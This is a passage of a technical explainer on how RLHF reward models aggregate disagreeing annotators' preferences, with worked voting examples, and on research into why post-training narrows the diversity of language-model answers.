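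Written rules have one clear advantage over ratings. People can agree on them before seeing any answers, so a charming reply can't influence their decision. But the developer still has to train the model to follow them. OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update.

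## How pooling comparisons can override a majority

When annotators disagree, fitting a single reward model to all their comparisons settles the disagreement by some rule, even if the developer never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under idealised conditions, the reward model ranks answers as a Borda count does, by their total wins over all the others. A well-known weakness of this voting method is that an option most voters prefer to every alternative can still lose.

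### A majority favourite that loses

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to the same prompt. Of these, 51 rank them A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 51 to 49 and beats C by the same margin, while everyone prefers B to C. Across all the pairwise comparisons, B wins 149 times (49 over A and 100 over C), A wins 102 times and C wins 49 times. This tally, known as the Borda count, puts B first, although a majority of the annotators ranked A first.

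Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these 300 judgements gives B a reward of 0.71, A a reward of 0 and C a reward of −0.80. The table compares the real votes with the ones these rewards predict.

| Contest | Real votes | Predicted by the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51 to 49 | 33 to 67 |
| A against C | 51 to 49 | 69 to 31 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 82 to 18 |

B's unanimous win over C raises B's score, and a single score per answer can't also reflect that B loses to A. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal trained model gives B 99.9% of the time.

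Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that this always happens. The fit is as good as it can be when, for every answer y,

real win rate of y = average over rivals z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z))

For example, the predictions for A are wrong in both contests, but they add up to 33 + 69 = 102, A's actual number of wins. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer that wins more often overall must have a higher reward.

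Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons for each prompt and compute scores from features that many answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model restricted to a linear function of such features can't implement the Borda count. The theorem therefore describes the result the method aims at, which a real reward model only approximates.

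Halpern and colleagues relax the second condition in their proof by allowing some answers to come up for comparison more often than others. Wins over the common answers then count for more. In the example, B comes first as long as C makes up more than 2% of the answers drawn. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on how often annotators see C, which they all consider worse than B. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of paraphrases in the data can change the rewards even though it reflects nobody's preferences.

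Pooling can also override majorities larger than 51 to 49. With three answers and the same two rankings, A comes first only if more than two-thirds of the annotators prefer it. With ten answers, A could need more than 90% if its supporters all put B second and everyone else puts B first and A last.

### Whether B is the better choice

There is a good case for B, because it is nobody's last choice, whereas 49 people like A least. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over ones with a narrow majority behind them. They also give the classic criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

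B may also do people more good on average, but the rankings don't show whether it does. In the table below, utility is how much an answer is worth to each person, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | The 51 value A, B, C at | The 49 value A, B, C at | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

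Both cases produce the same rankings, so no method that uses only the rankings can choose the better answer in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which barely helps the majority and seriously harms students who need the money.

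The Borda count doesn't reliably find compromises either. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, imagine a model that has to use the same strategy for three different prompts. One strategy is the best for two of the prompts and the worst for the third, while a compromise strategy is second best for all three. The first strategy wins the Borda count by 4 points to 3. But if the first strategy is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three prompts and the compromise is worth 0.9 on each, the compromise is better by 2.7 to 2. The "voters" here are prompts, so this loss can occur even when all the annotators agree.

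Annotators who understand the rule can also exploit it. If 48 of A's 51 supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 101 and A wins with 102. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. It would matter most where the people giving feedback care about the result, as a product's users might.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Sometimes there is no majority favourite to override. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds of all annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The group's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

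A single score for each answer can't represent this, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, put it in numbers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle should therefore add up to about 2.08. But the gaps between any three scores, taken in a circle, always add up to zero:

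(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The best the reward model can do is give all three answers the same score, so training leaves their proportions unchanged.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, even with only three annotators, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. That cycle could be among poor answers, where it wouldn't affect which answer comes first.

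### How much people can lose

Overriding a majority matters less if people end up nearly as well off. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore ask how much average utility a training method can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. If the best possible model would give people 0.8 on average and the trained model gives them 0.4, the distortion is 2. They rate each method by its highest distortion over all possible populations.

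They assume that people choose with some randomness, according to their own utilities u:

P(a person prefers x to y) = sigmoid(s × (u(x) − u(y)))

The number s sets how closely choices follow utilities. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) With s at 5, someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but only 62% of the time if the values are 1 and 0.9. Mild preferences therefore produce near ties, so the pooled votes contain some information about how much people care.

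Under this assumption, B now beats A by about 68 to 32 in case 1, because A's supporters only slightly prefer it to B. In case 2, A beats B by about 69 to 31. The reward model would put the better answer first in both cases.

The information is incomplete, however, because the sigmoid flattens out. With s at 5, raising the utility gap tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, moves the probability only about four times as far from 50%, so strong preferences count for less than they should. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below s/2. At s = 5, any method can therefore leave people with only about 40% of the best achievable average utility.

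They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which works from the votes directly and doesn't reduce them to a score:

| Setting | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model may move any distance from the starting model | Between about s and a multiple of s² | About s/2 |
| Limited KL divergence, answers drawn independently for comparison | Can grow exponentially with s | About s/2 |
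| Limited KL divergence, answers drawn in related pairs | No upper limit, even for a fixed s | About s/2 |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The claim that RLHF's distortion is unbounded depends on a limit on how far training can move the model, a particular way of pairing answers, and the least favourable population and starting model. RLHF has no guaranteed limit on distortion in that setting, but the result doesn't show that real assistants come close to such losses.

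In this example, limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point can do harm. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and never writes C, but annotators compare all three. The comparisons with C still raise B's reward above A's, so training steers the model towards B because of an answer it would never give. If annotators had compared only A and B, A's reward would have been slightly higher.

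In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that this kind of mismatch, not RLHF itself, causes the exponential losses. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. Over a representative range of settings for the KL penalty, its distortion is roughly proportional to s × L, where L is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model gives it. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, L is about 3. When the two match exactly, the distortion is proportional to s, which is the best any method can guarantee, apart from a constant factor. They therefore call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning that it does reasonably well when judged by average utility. They accept that a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but find the loss fairly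 moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the second narrows the conditions under which the first one's bad result occurs without refuting it. Whether real training meets the better conditions depends on where the compared answers come from. InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers from OpenAI's own models, which should keep the mismatch small. Tülu 3's preference pairs included answers from other developers' models, which could increase the mismatch, as could the deliberately varied answers in the Community Alignment dataset.

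### When one person labels each pair

Xiao and colleagues defend RLHF by a different standard, which is whether it respects majorities. They note that developers usually have only one person label each pair of answers, so the recorded vote is 1 to 0. They prove that, with one label per pair, the reward model always ranks first any answer that beats all the others, and reproduces the majority's whole ranking whenever the majorities are consistent with one another. The first result holds because no other answer can match the winner's total number of wins.

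However, the "majority" here is a majority of the recorded labels, and each pair's label comes from just one person. In the example with 51 and 49 annotators, suppose a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair according to their own ranking. A wins both its contests only 26% of the time, B wins both its contests 49% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 25%. B is therefore still almost twice as likely as A to come first. If one annotator ranks all three answers, as InstructGPT's annotators did, A comes first 51% of the time, but only because 51% is the chance of picking one of A's supporters.

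A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If thousands of similar prompts have one label each, the model tends to learn how often people prefer one kind of answer to another, which pools their votes again. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the property "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of hiring more annotators.

When each pair has several labels, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair first and training the reward model on the results. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats. A then beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already reduce their labels to majority votes, so the Borda result doesn't describe them.

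The two defences of RLHF don't support each other. In case 1, a method that respects the majority chooses A and gives up almost half of the achievable average utility. Xiao and colleagues would count that as a success if the labels recorded the majority correctly, while Oko and colleagues would count it as a loss. Both analyses assume that a label records which answer somebody preferred, but only one assumes that the randomness of people's choices also reveals how strongly they preferred it.

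### Other ways to combine preferences

Researchers have proposed several alternatives that each make the rule for handling disagreement explicit. The table applies them to the groups of 51 and 49 annotators, assuming that people always choose according to their ranking and that the KL penalty has no effect.

| Method | What it maximises or matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Average win rate against the answers drawn for comparison | B |
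| Majority vote on each pair, then RLHF | Number of other answers beaten | A |
| Nash learning | Win rate against the strongest possible opponent | A |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Utility of the worst-off group | Mostly B in case 1, mostly A in case 2 |
| Group preference matching | Share of people who rank each answer first | A 51% of the time, B 49% |
| Personalization | Each user's own utility | A for 51 people, B for 49 |

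Nash learning treats the choice of answers as a game in which two players each decide how often to give each answer. A player's score is the share of people who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the other player's. The method looks for a mixture of answers that no opponent can beat on average. It doesn't need a consistent ranking, and in a Condorcet cycle it gives each answer a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which amounts to the same thing without the KL limit. In its example, three of five voters rank blue first, but the Borda count chooses red by 7 points to 6.

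Nash learning has the best guarantee on average utility in Gölz and colleagues' analysis, but it can serve minorities poorly. If people always choose according to their ranking and 51 out of 100 prefer A to B, it gives A every time, even if A is useless to the other 49.

MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off group instead. In case 1 it would give B about 91% of the time and A 9%, which is worth 0.91 on average to both groups. In case 2 it would give A 90% of the time and B 10%, and both groups would again get 0.91. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring how much each answer is worth to each group, on the same scale for both, and the rankings don't contain this information. MaxMin-RLHF also gives a small group with extreme preferences as much influence as a large one.

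Xiao and colleagues propose group preference matching as their strongest standard, and prove that ordinary RLHF doesn't always meet it. They suggest approximating it by the share of annotators who rank each answer first. The model would then keep giving minority answers, but a user would often get an answer that suits somebody else. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a related rule that follows the preferences of one person picked at random. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, since a false ranking could only make the result worse for the person who gave it.

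Personalization avoids the vote and gives both groups their first choice. It requires enough feedback from each user or group to learn what they want, and it works only when an answer affects nobody else. It wouldn't work for kidney allocation, one of the problems Wojtowicz and colleagues study, because a model can't give each patient the decision that patient would prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work connecting these methods to social choice is still in preprint and isn't yet settled practice.

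### Evidence from real preferences

The case against pooling rests much more on proofs than on measurements. The guarantees for Nash learning, for example, are worst-case results and don't show that users of a trained model would be more satisfied.

Dong and colleagues provide some evidence from real data. They split a reward model's error into two parts. One arises because the model can't tell certain answers apart. The other would remain even if the model could, because no single score fits the pooled preferences. They tested this on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, using two language models to represent the items. As the representations became more detailed, the first kind of error fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Real preferences therefore conflict in ways that a single score can't capture. But the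 second kind of error can occur without a cycle, as it does in the vote between A, B and C, so it doesn't show how often a majority's favourite loses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a partial remedy on Anthropic's comparisons, in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and the range revealed where the two standards conflicted. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, often exploit this conflict. When the researchers penalised answers with a wide range of scores, the reward model preferred jailbroken answers far less often. The method therefore found a disagreement that an ordinary reward model would have hidden, though it was between two sets of instructions, not between groups of people.

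A direct test would have many people rank the same answers, then count how often the majority's favourite gets a lower reward than another answer. The best-known datasets each have only part of what this requires. InstructGPT's data contain full rankings, but usually from only one person per set of answers. Community Alignment has many people's judgements of the same set of answers. But if those people only chose a favourite, as participants in the accompanying survey did, their choices don't show how they would have ranked the rest.

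## Why training narrows the range of answers

The rule for combining votes matters when annotators disagree, but training can also narrow a model's answers when everyone agrees that many of them are equally good, as with jokes about coffee. The ideal result of RLHF keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. For this narrowing to happen, something other than quality has to raise the reward of some answers above others. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that familiar answers get higher rewards.

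### A preference for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they often judge text that is easy to take in as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues expect annotators to do the same, and call the result typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it, since a base model learns to predict ordinary text. The reward is then

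r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is the answer's real quality, π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal trained model gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y))

The last factor is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so the whole expression simplifies to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

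If three jokes are equally funny, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Only the power remains.

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Power 2 (α equal to β) | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| Power 4 (α three times β) | 87% | 11% | 2% |

Joke C almost disappears in the last row, although nobody thinks it is worse than the others. A stronger KL penalty weakens this effect but can't remove it, because the power stays above 1 whenever α is positive.

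The bias mainly affects choices between answers of similar quality. With α and β both at 0.1, joke C would draw level with joke A if its real quality were 0.18 higher than joke A's, a gap so small that unbiased annotators would prefer C only 55% of the time. This kind of narrowing should therefore be worst where answers are hardest to rank.

*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and found that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

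However, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. The more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, and annotators would then be right to prefer it. For a joke or a poem, correctness hardly measures quality.

We also can't tell from the estimates how much narrowing to expect. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. We therefore can't put 0.57 straight into the formula, which would give a power of 6.7 when β is 0.1. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. If the ratings and the reward use the same scale, the power would be about 1.06, which would leave the three jokes at roughly 51%, 30% and 19%. There is good evidence that the bias exists, but much weaker evidence that it explains most of the narrowing.

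If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a taste annotators share doesn't average out as preference data grow.

### How the measure affects the result

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a different answer. The commonest method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers sample several answers to one prompt and calculate

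diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Three answers whose pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a diversity of 0.2.

The Vendi Score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of answers. Ten identical answers score 1 and ten unrelated ones score 10. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have λs of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of 1.38, so the second adds little to the first.

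Embeddings and word counts can give opposite results when used to measure diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared a base model, Olmo 3 7B, with a reasoning model built on it. On prompts for stories, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model told more similar stories in more varied language. Someone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that post-training had made the model more diverse.

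A third approach sorts answers into clusters and counts the clusters. Liu's finding that 40% of TruthfulQA questions had only one answer came from grouping answers by the pairs of adjacent letters they share. Grouping the same answers by embeddings raised the figure to 79%. On 322 of the 790 questions, the answers varied enough in wording to form several letter-pair clusters but were close enough in meaning to form a single embedding cluster. Using language models to judge whether one answer implies another produced more clusters than the letter pairs did, because the models treated paraphrases with different details as distinct.

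Clusters also depend on how similar two answers must be before they merge, which Liu sets at a similarity of at least 0.4. A higher threshold should merge fewer answers and so leave fewer questions with a single cluster, but Liu reports that the share of such questions rises from 28% at a threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5. Either the description of the rule or the figures must contain an error. Comparisons between two models under the same rule are safer than the absolute numbers.

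Some of the drop in diversity is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one of two coding tests. This method can't be applied to stories, because they aren't correct or incorrect.

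### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after its remedy, verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. In the paper's example, a model asked five times for one joke gave the same pun about a mugging every time, but produced five different jokes when asked for them together. The reasoning is that the most typical response to a request for one joke is a single familiar joke, whereas a request for a set of jokes with probabilities calls for a varied set, which should resemble the range the model learned in pretraining.

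Zhang and colleagues tried this on poems, stories and jokes with models from several developers, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For each task, they collected 30 answers to each of 100 prompts. They scored diversity with embeddings on a scale from 0 to 100 and had people rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Measure | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
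|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems | People | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories | People | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes | People | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

*Verbalized Sampling* emphasises the comparison between the first and last columns of figures, where diversity roughly doubles for poems and jokes. But simply asking for five answers achieves 59% to 89% of the gain measured with embeddings. Including probabilities in the request adds almost nothing for jokes but matters more for stories, where people noticed hardly any difference without them. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones, and asking only for answers with low probabilities increased diversity further.

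An outside test found less benefit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for as many answers as possible to simple questions and measured how much of the range they covered. GPT-4o covered 92.8% within its first 100 answers when simply asked for all the answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B did about equally well either way. With the instructions in the system prompt, as in the original method, the version with probabilities did slightly better than the plain one at 100 answers, but both did worse than an ordinary request. Listing facts is a different task from writing stories, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other.

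The method's success is weak support for typicality bias as the cause. When a model writes five jokes in one reply, the first four are in its context as it writes the fifth, and good lists avoid repetition. Asking for a list would therefore increase diversity whatever had reduced it. The result does show that much of the variety survives post-training. By Zhang and colleagues' own measure, the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity without further training.

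### Which training stage narrows the answers

An assistant's answers can vary much less than its base model's. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. For each question, the base version's answers formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the assistant's formed 3.58. Both versions had the same pretraining, so post-training is the likely cause. The comparison can't show which stage of post-training was responsible, because Alibaba has not released a version with SFT alone.

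The gap also depends on the model and on the length of its answers. Two other assistants, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, averaged 7.27 and 7.87 clusters on the same questions. In a smaller test with Qwen3, Liu raised the limit on each answer from 40 tokens to 200, and the assistant's average rose from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. Its longer answers varied nearly as much as the base model's short ones.

To separate the stages, Liu used Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B whose intermediate version is public. The average fell from 9.28 clusters to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages lowered it by almost the same amount. Liu blames DPO because the share of questions with a single cluster rose at that stage, but it rose by only five questions in 200. In Tülu 3, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT and recovered to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR.

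Such comparisons each follow a single training recipe, so they can't separate the effect of a stage's method from the effect of its data. Karouzos and colleagues were better able to separate the two because the Allen Institute released several lines of Olmo 3 that start from the same base model. In SFT, the Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models, while the Instruct line learned from a wider mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to RLVR, skipping SFT and DPO.

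The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came in SFT. Karouzos and colleagues describe Instruct as collapsing at DPO, although the loss listed for its SFT is larger (−38). This is because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, when it had only 38% of the base model's diversity. Training on more varied sources raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%, so DPO was the first stage at which Instruct itself became less diverse. However, nobody trained an Instruct model on the more varied data directly from the base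 model, so the −38 combines the effects of two rounds of SFT that can't be separated.

How much DPO narrows a model's range of answers depends on the training that comes before it. DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity and more than a third of Instruct's. Preference training would therefore look nearly harmless in a study of Think alone, but responsible for much of the loss in a study of Instruct alone. The DPO data also differed somewhat between the two models, so the earlier training may not explain the whole difference. Because Olmo 3 used DPO, none of these figures measures RLHF in the strict sense.

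RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model much. But its rewards came from programs or other automatic scoring rather than people's comparisons, and its training had no KL penalty. It also improved the model less. The RL-Zero versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93%.

SFT doesn't always narrow answers either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model's diversity with that of the data it should match, and finds that some models start out too varied. Fine-tuning could therefore increase or decrease diversity to bring it closer to the target, depending on the model and the dataset. Narrow examples from two teachers would then reduce diversity because the target itself is narrow.

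Karouzos and colleagues also had the Think models answer without reasoning first. On almost every task, diversity did not recover, and they conclude that changing how a trained model is used cannot solve the problem alone. That conclusion is broader than their experiment supports, because they changed only whether the model reasoned. Verbalized sampling changes the request, and it recovers a good deal of diversity from trained models.

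### Favourites the base model already had

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the narrowing to an even earlier stage of training. They put 100 open-ended questions to versions of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 taken after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, asking each question 50 times. The answers were already very similar after SFT, with average similarities above 0.7 for most questions. The later stages increased similarity only slightly, and the questions that drew the most uniform answers after SFT continued to do so.

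This rules out the idea that preference training creates most of the similarity in these models. The comparison can't show whether SFT created the similarity, because it includes no base models. Fortier and colleagues left them out because base models need special prompts to answer questions at all.

They used metaphors to find out what SFT adds. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 of the LIMA examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. Then they asked for 100 metaphors on each topic. The model clearly favoured certain metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though less so for hope. Since SFT included no examples on these topics, the model must have learned the associations in pretraining.

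Next they added one metaphor for each topic to the training data, using the same prompt they would later test. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, the model produced that image 48% to 92% of the time. When it used the sixth most common image, the model produced that image only 1% to 12% of the time. When it compared the topic to a food, the model did not adopt it. For example, after training on "time is a sandwich", the model still wrote that time is a river in 48% of its answers.

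Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can amplify an existing convergence but not introduce a new one. Their follow-up weakens the claim that SFT can't introduce one, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time once it appeared five to seven times in the training data. Commercial training sets contain millions of examples, so a phrase could easily recur that often. The experiments do show that familiar images need far less repetition than strange ones.

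Finally, they tried to produce the same convergence in base models without training them further. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence about time, it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put a cheerful assistant's greeting before the same sentence, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Answers on other topics converged less. Qwen3's most common image for nostalgia, a ghost, appeared in only 16% of its answers.

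So a base model can give more varied answers than an assistant, but narrow them as soon as the text suggests that an assistant is speaking. It may have learned to do this from the large amount of assistant-written text now on the web. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting because its pretraining data contained more of this text. If so, some of the convergence they trace to pretraining began in the post-training of earlier models. They can't tell whether this happened because they didn't examine the pretraining data.

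These results fit part of the formula for typicality bias. Raising probabilities to a power amplifies the answers that are already most likely, while an answer that starts near zero stays near zero. But here the amplification happened in SFT, which doesn't use comparisons between answers, so bias in annotators' comparisons can't be its only source. The formula also keeps equally good answers in the same order of likelihood, whereas the most common image for some topics changed between the base model, the version with SFT and Meta's finished assistant. Fortier and colleagues suspect that a base model has several sets of likely answers and that different training data bring out different ones.

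### A collapse wrongly blamed on RLHF

The best-known early account of this narrowing wrongly attributed it to RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher known as Janus at the AI safety company Conjecture, originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that follows instructions. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer, and often gave the next word a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number up to 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

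Janus also tested whether the model had merely become more confident. Developers can make a model's choices more varied by raising its temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next word. If training had only raised every probability to some power, a higher temperature should roughly have reversed the effect. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense before they became more varied. The trained model's ranking of favourite numbers also bore little relation to the base model's. *Mysteries of mode collapse* concludes that training had done more than sharpen existing preferences. The changing metaphors raise the same difficulty for typicality bias.

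Janus then learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. According to a correction at the top of the post and a separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used the same human feedback in a "similar but slightly different" way. Janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had questioned the assumption that it was trained with RLHF.

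A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of SFT. It also found that this model had collapsed more than models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied outputs than base models.

The correction doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse, because the original post also describes a model that OpenAI deliberately trained too far against a reward model for summaries. That model wrote nearly every summary to the same template, with the same spelling mistakes. *Verbalized Sampling* still cites the 2022 post as evidence that methods like RLHF can cause mode collapse. The summary model supports that citation, but the observations that made the post famous came from a model trained with SFT.

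## Whether less varied answers mean less creative work

Creative work has to be both new and good, and the variety of a model's answers doesn't directly measure either. A program that strings random words together almost never repeats itself, but its output isn't worth reading. A model could also give a brilliant answer and repeat it every time it was asked.

Suppose a user asks two models for ten story ideas each. The first gives eight different ideas, but only one in ten is good, so the user can expect 0.8 good ideas. The second gives three different ideas, but nine in ten are good, so the user can expect 2.7. The less varied model is more useful here, and the first would match it only if about a third of its ideas were good.

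Novelty also depends on who is judging. A story idea can be new to the person who asked for it but stale to an editor who has received it from fifty other people. Less varied answers could therefore improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike.

### Random numbers, games and poems

On some tasks, predictability is a fault. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses such tasks to compare the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with assistants built on them: Meta's Llama Instruct, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after its full training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the assistants strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, but by much less, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. By a standard measure, the assistants' answers were roughly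 ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, or more.

They then asked for ten random numbers at a time. A fair draw typically has three repeats, and has none only about once in 650 tries. The base models' sequences also had three repeats most often, but the assistants' most often had none, a mistake people tend to make when they invent random sequences.

The models also played two games against a program that had access to their probabilities. In rock paper scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most likely move, so a model that plays rock 60% of the time loses 60% of its rounds. In hide and seek, the program searched whichever of seven hiding places the model was most likely to choose.

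| 70B version | Rock paper scissors, wins minus losses (points) | Hide and seek, rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 86% |
| Base model | −15.0 | 75.5% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Tülu 3 after full training | −33.6 | 33.2% |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | 31.0% |

The Tülu 3 rows show one model at successive stages of training. In rock paper scissors, SFT lowered the score by 6 points and DPO, the preference training stage, lowered it by another 13. In hide and seek, SFT lowered it by 22 points and DPO by another 18. Preference training therefore accounts for a large part of the loss in both games. The last stage, RLVR, changed little.

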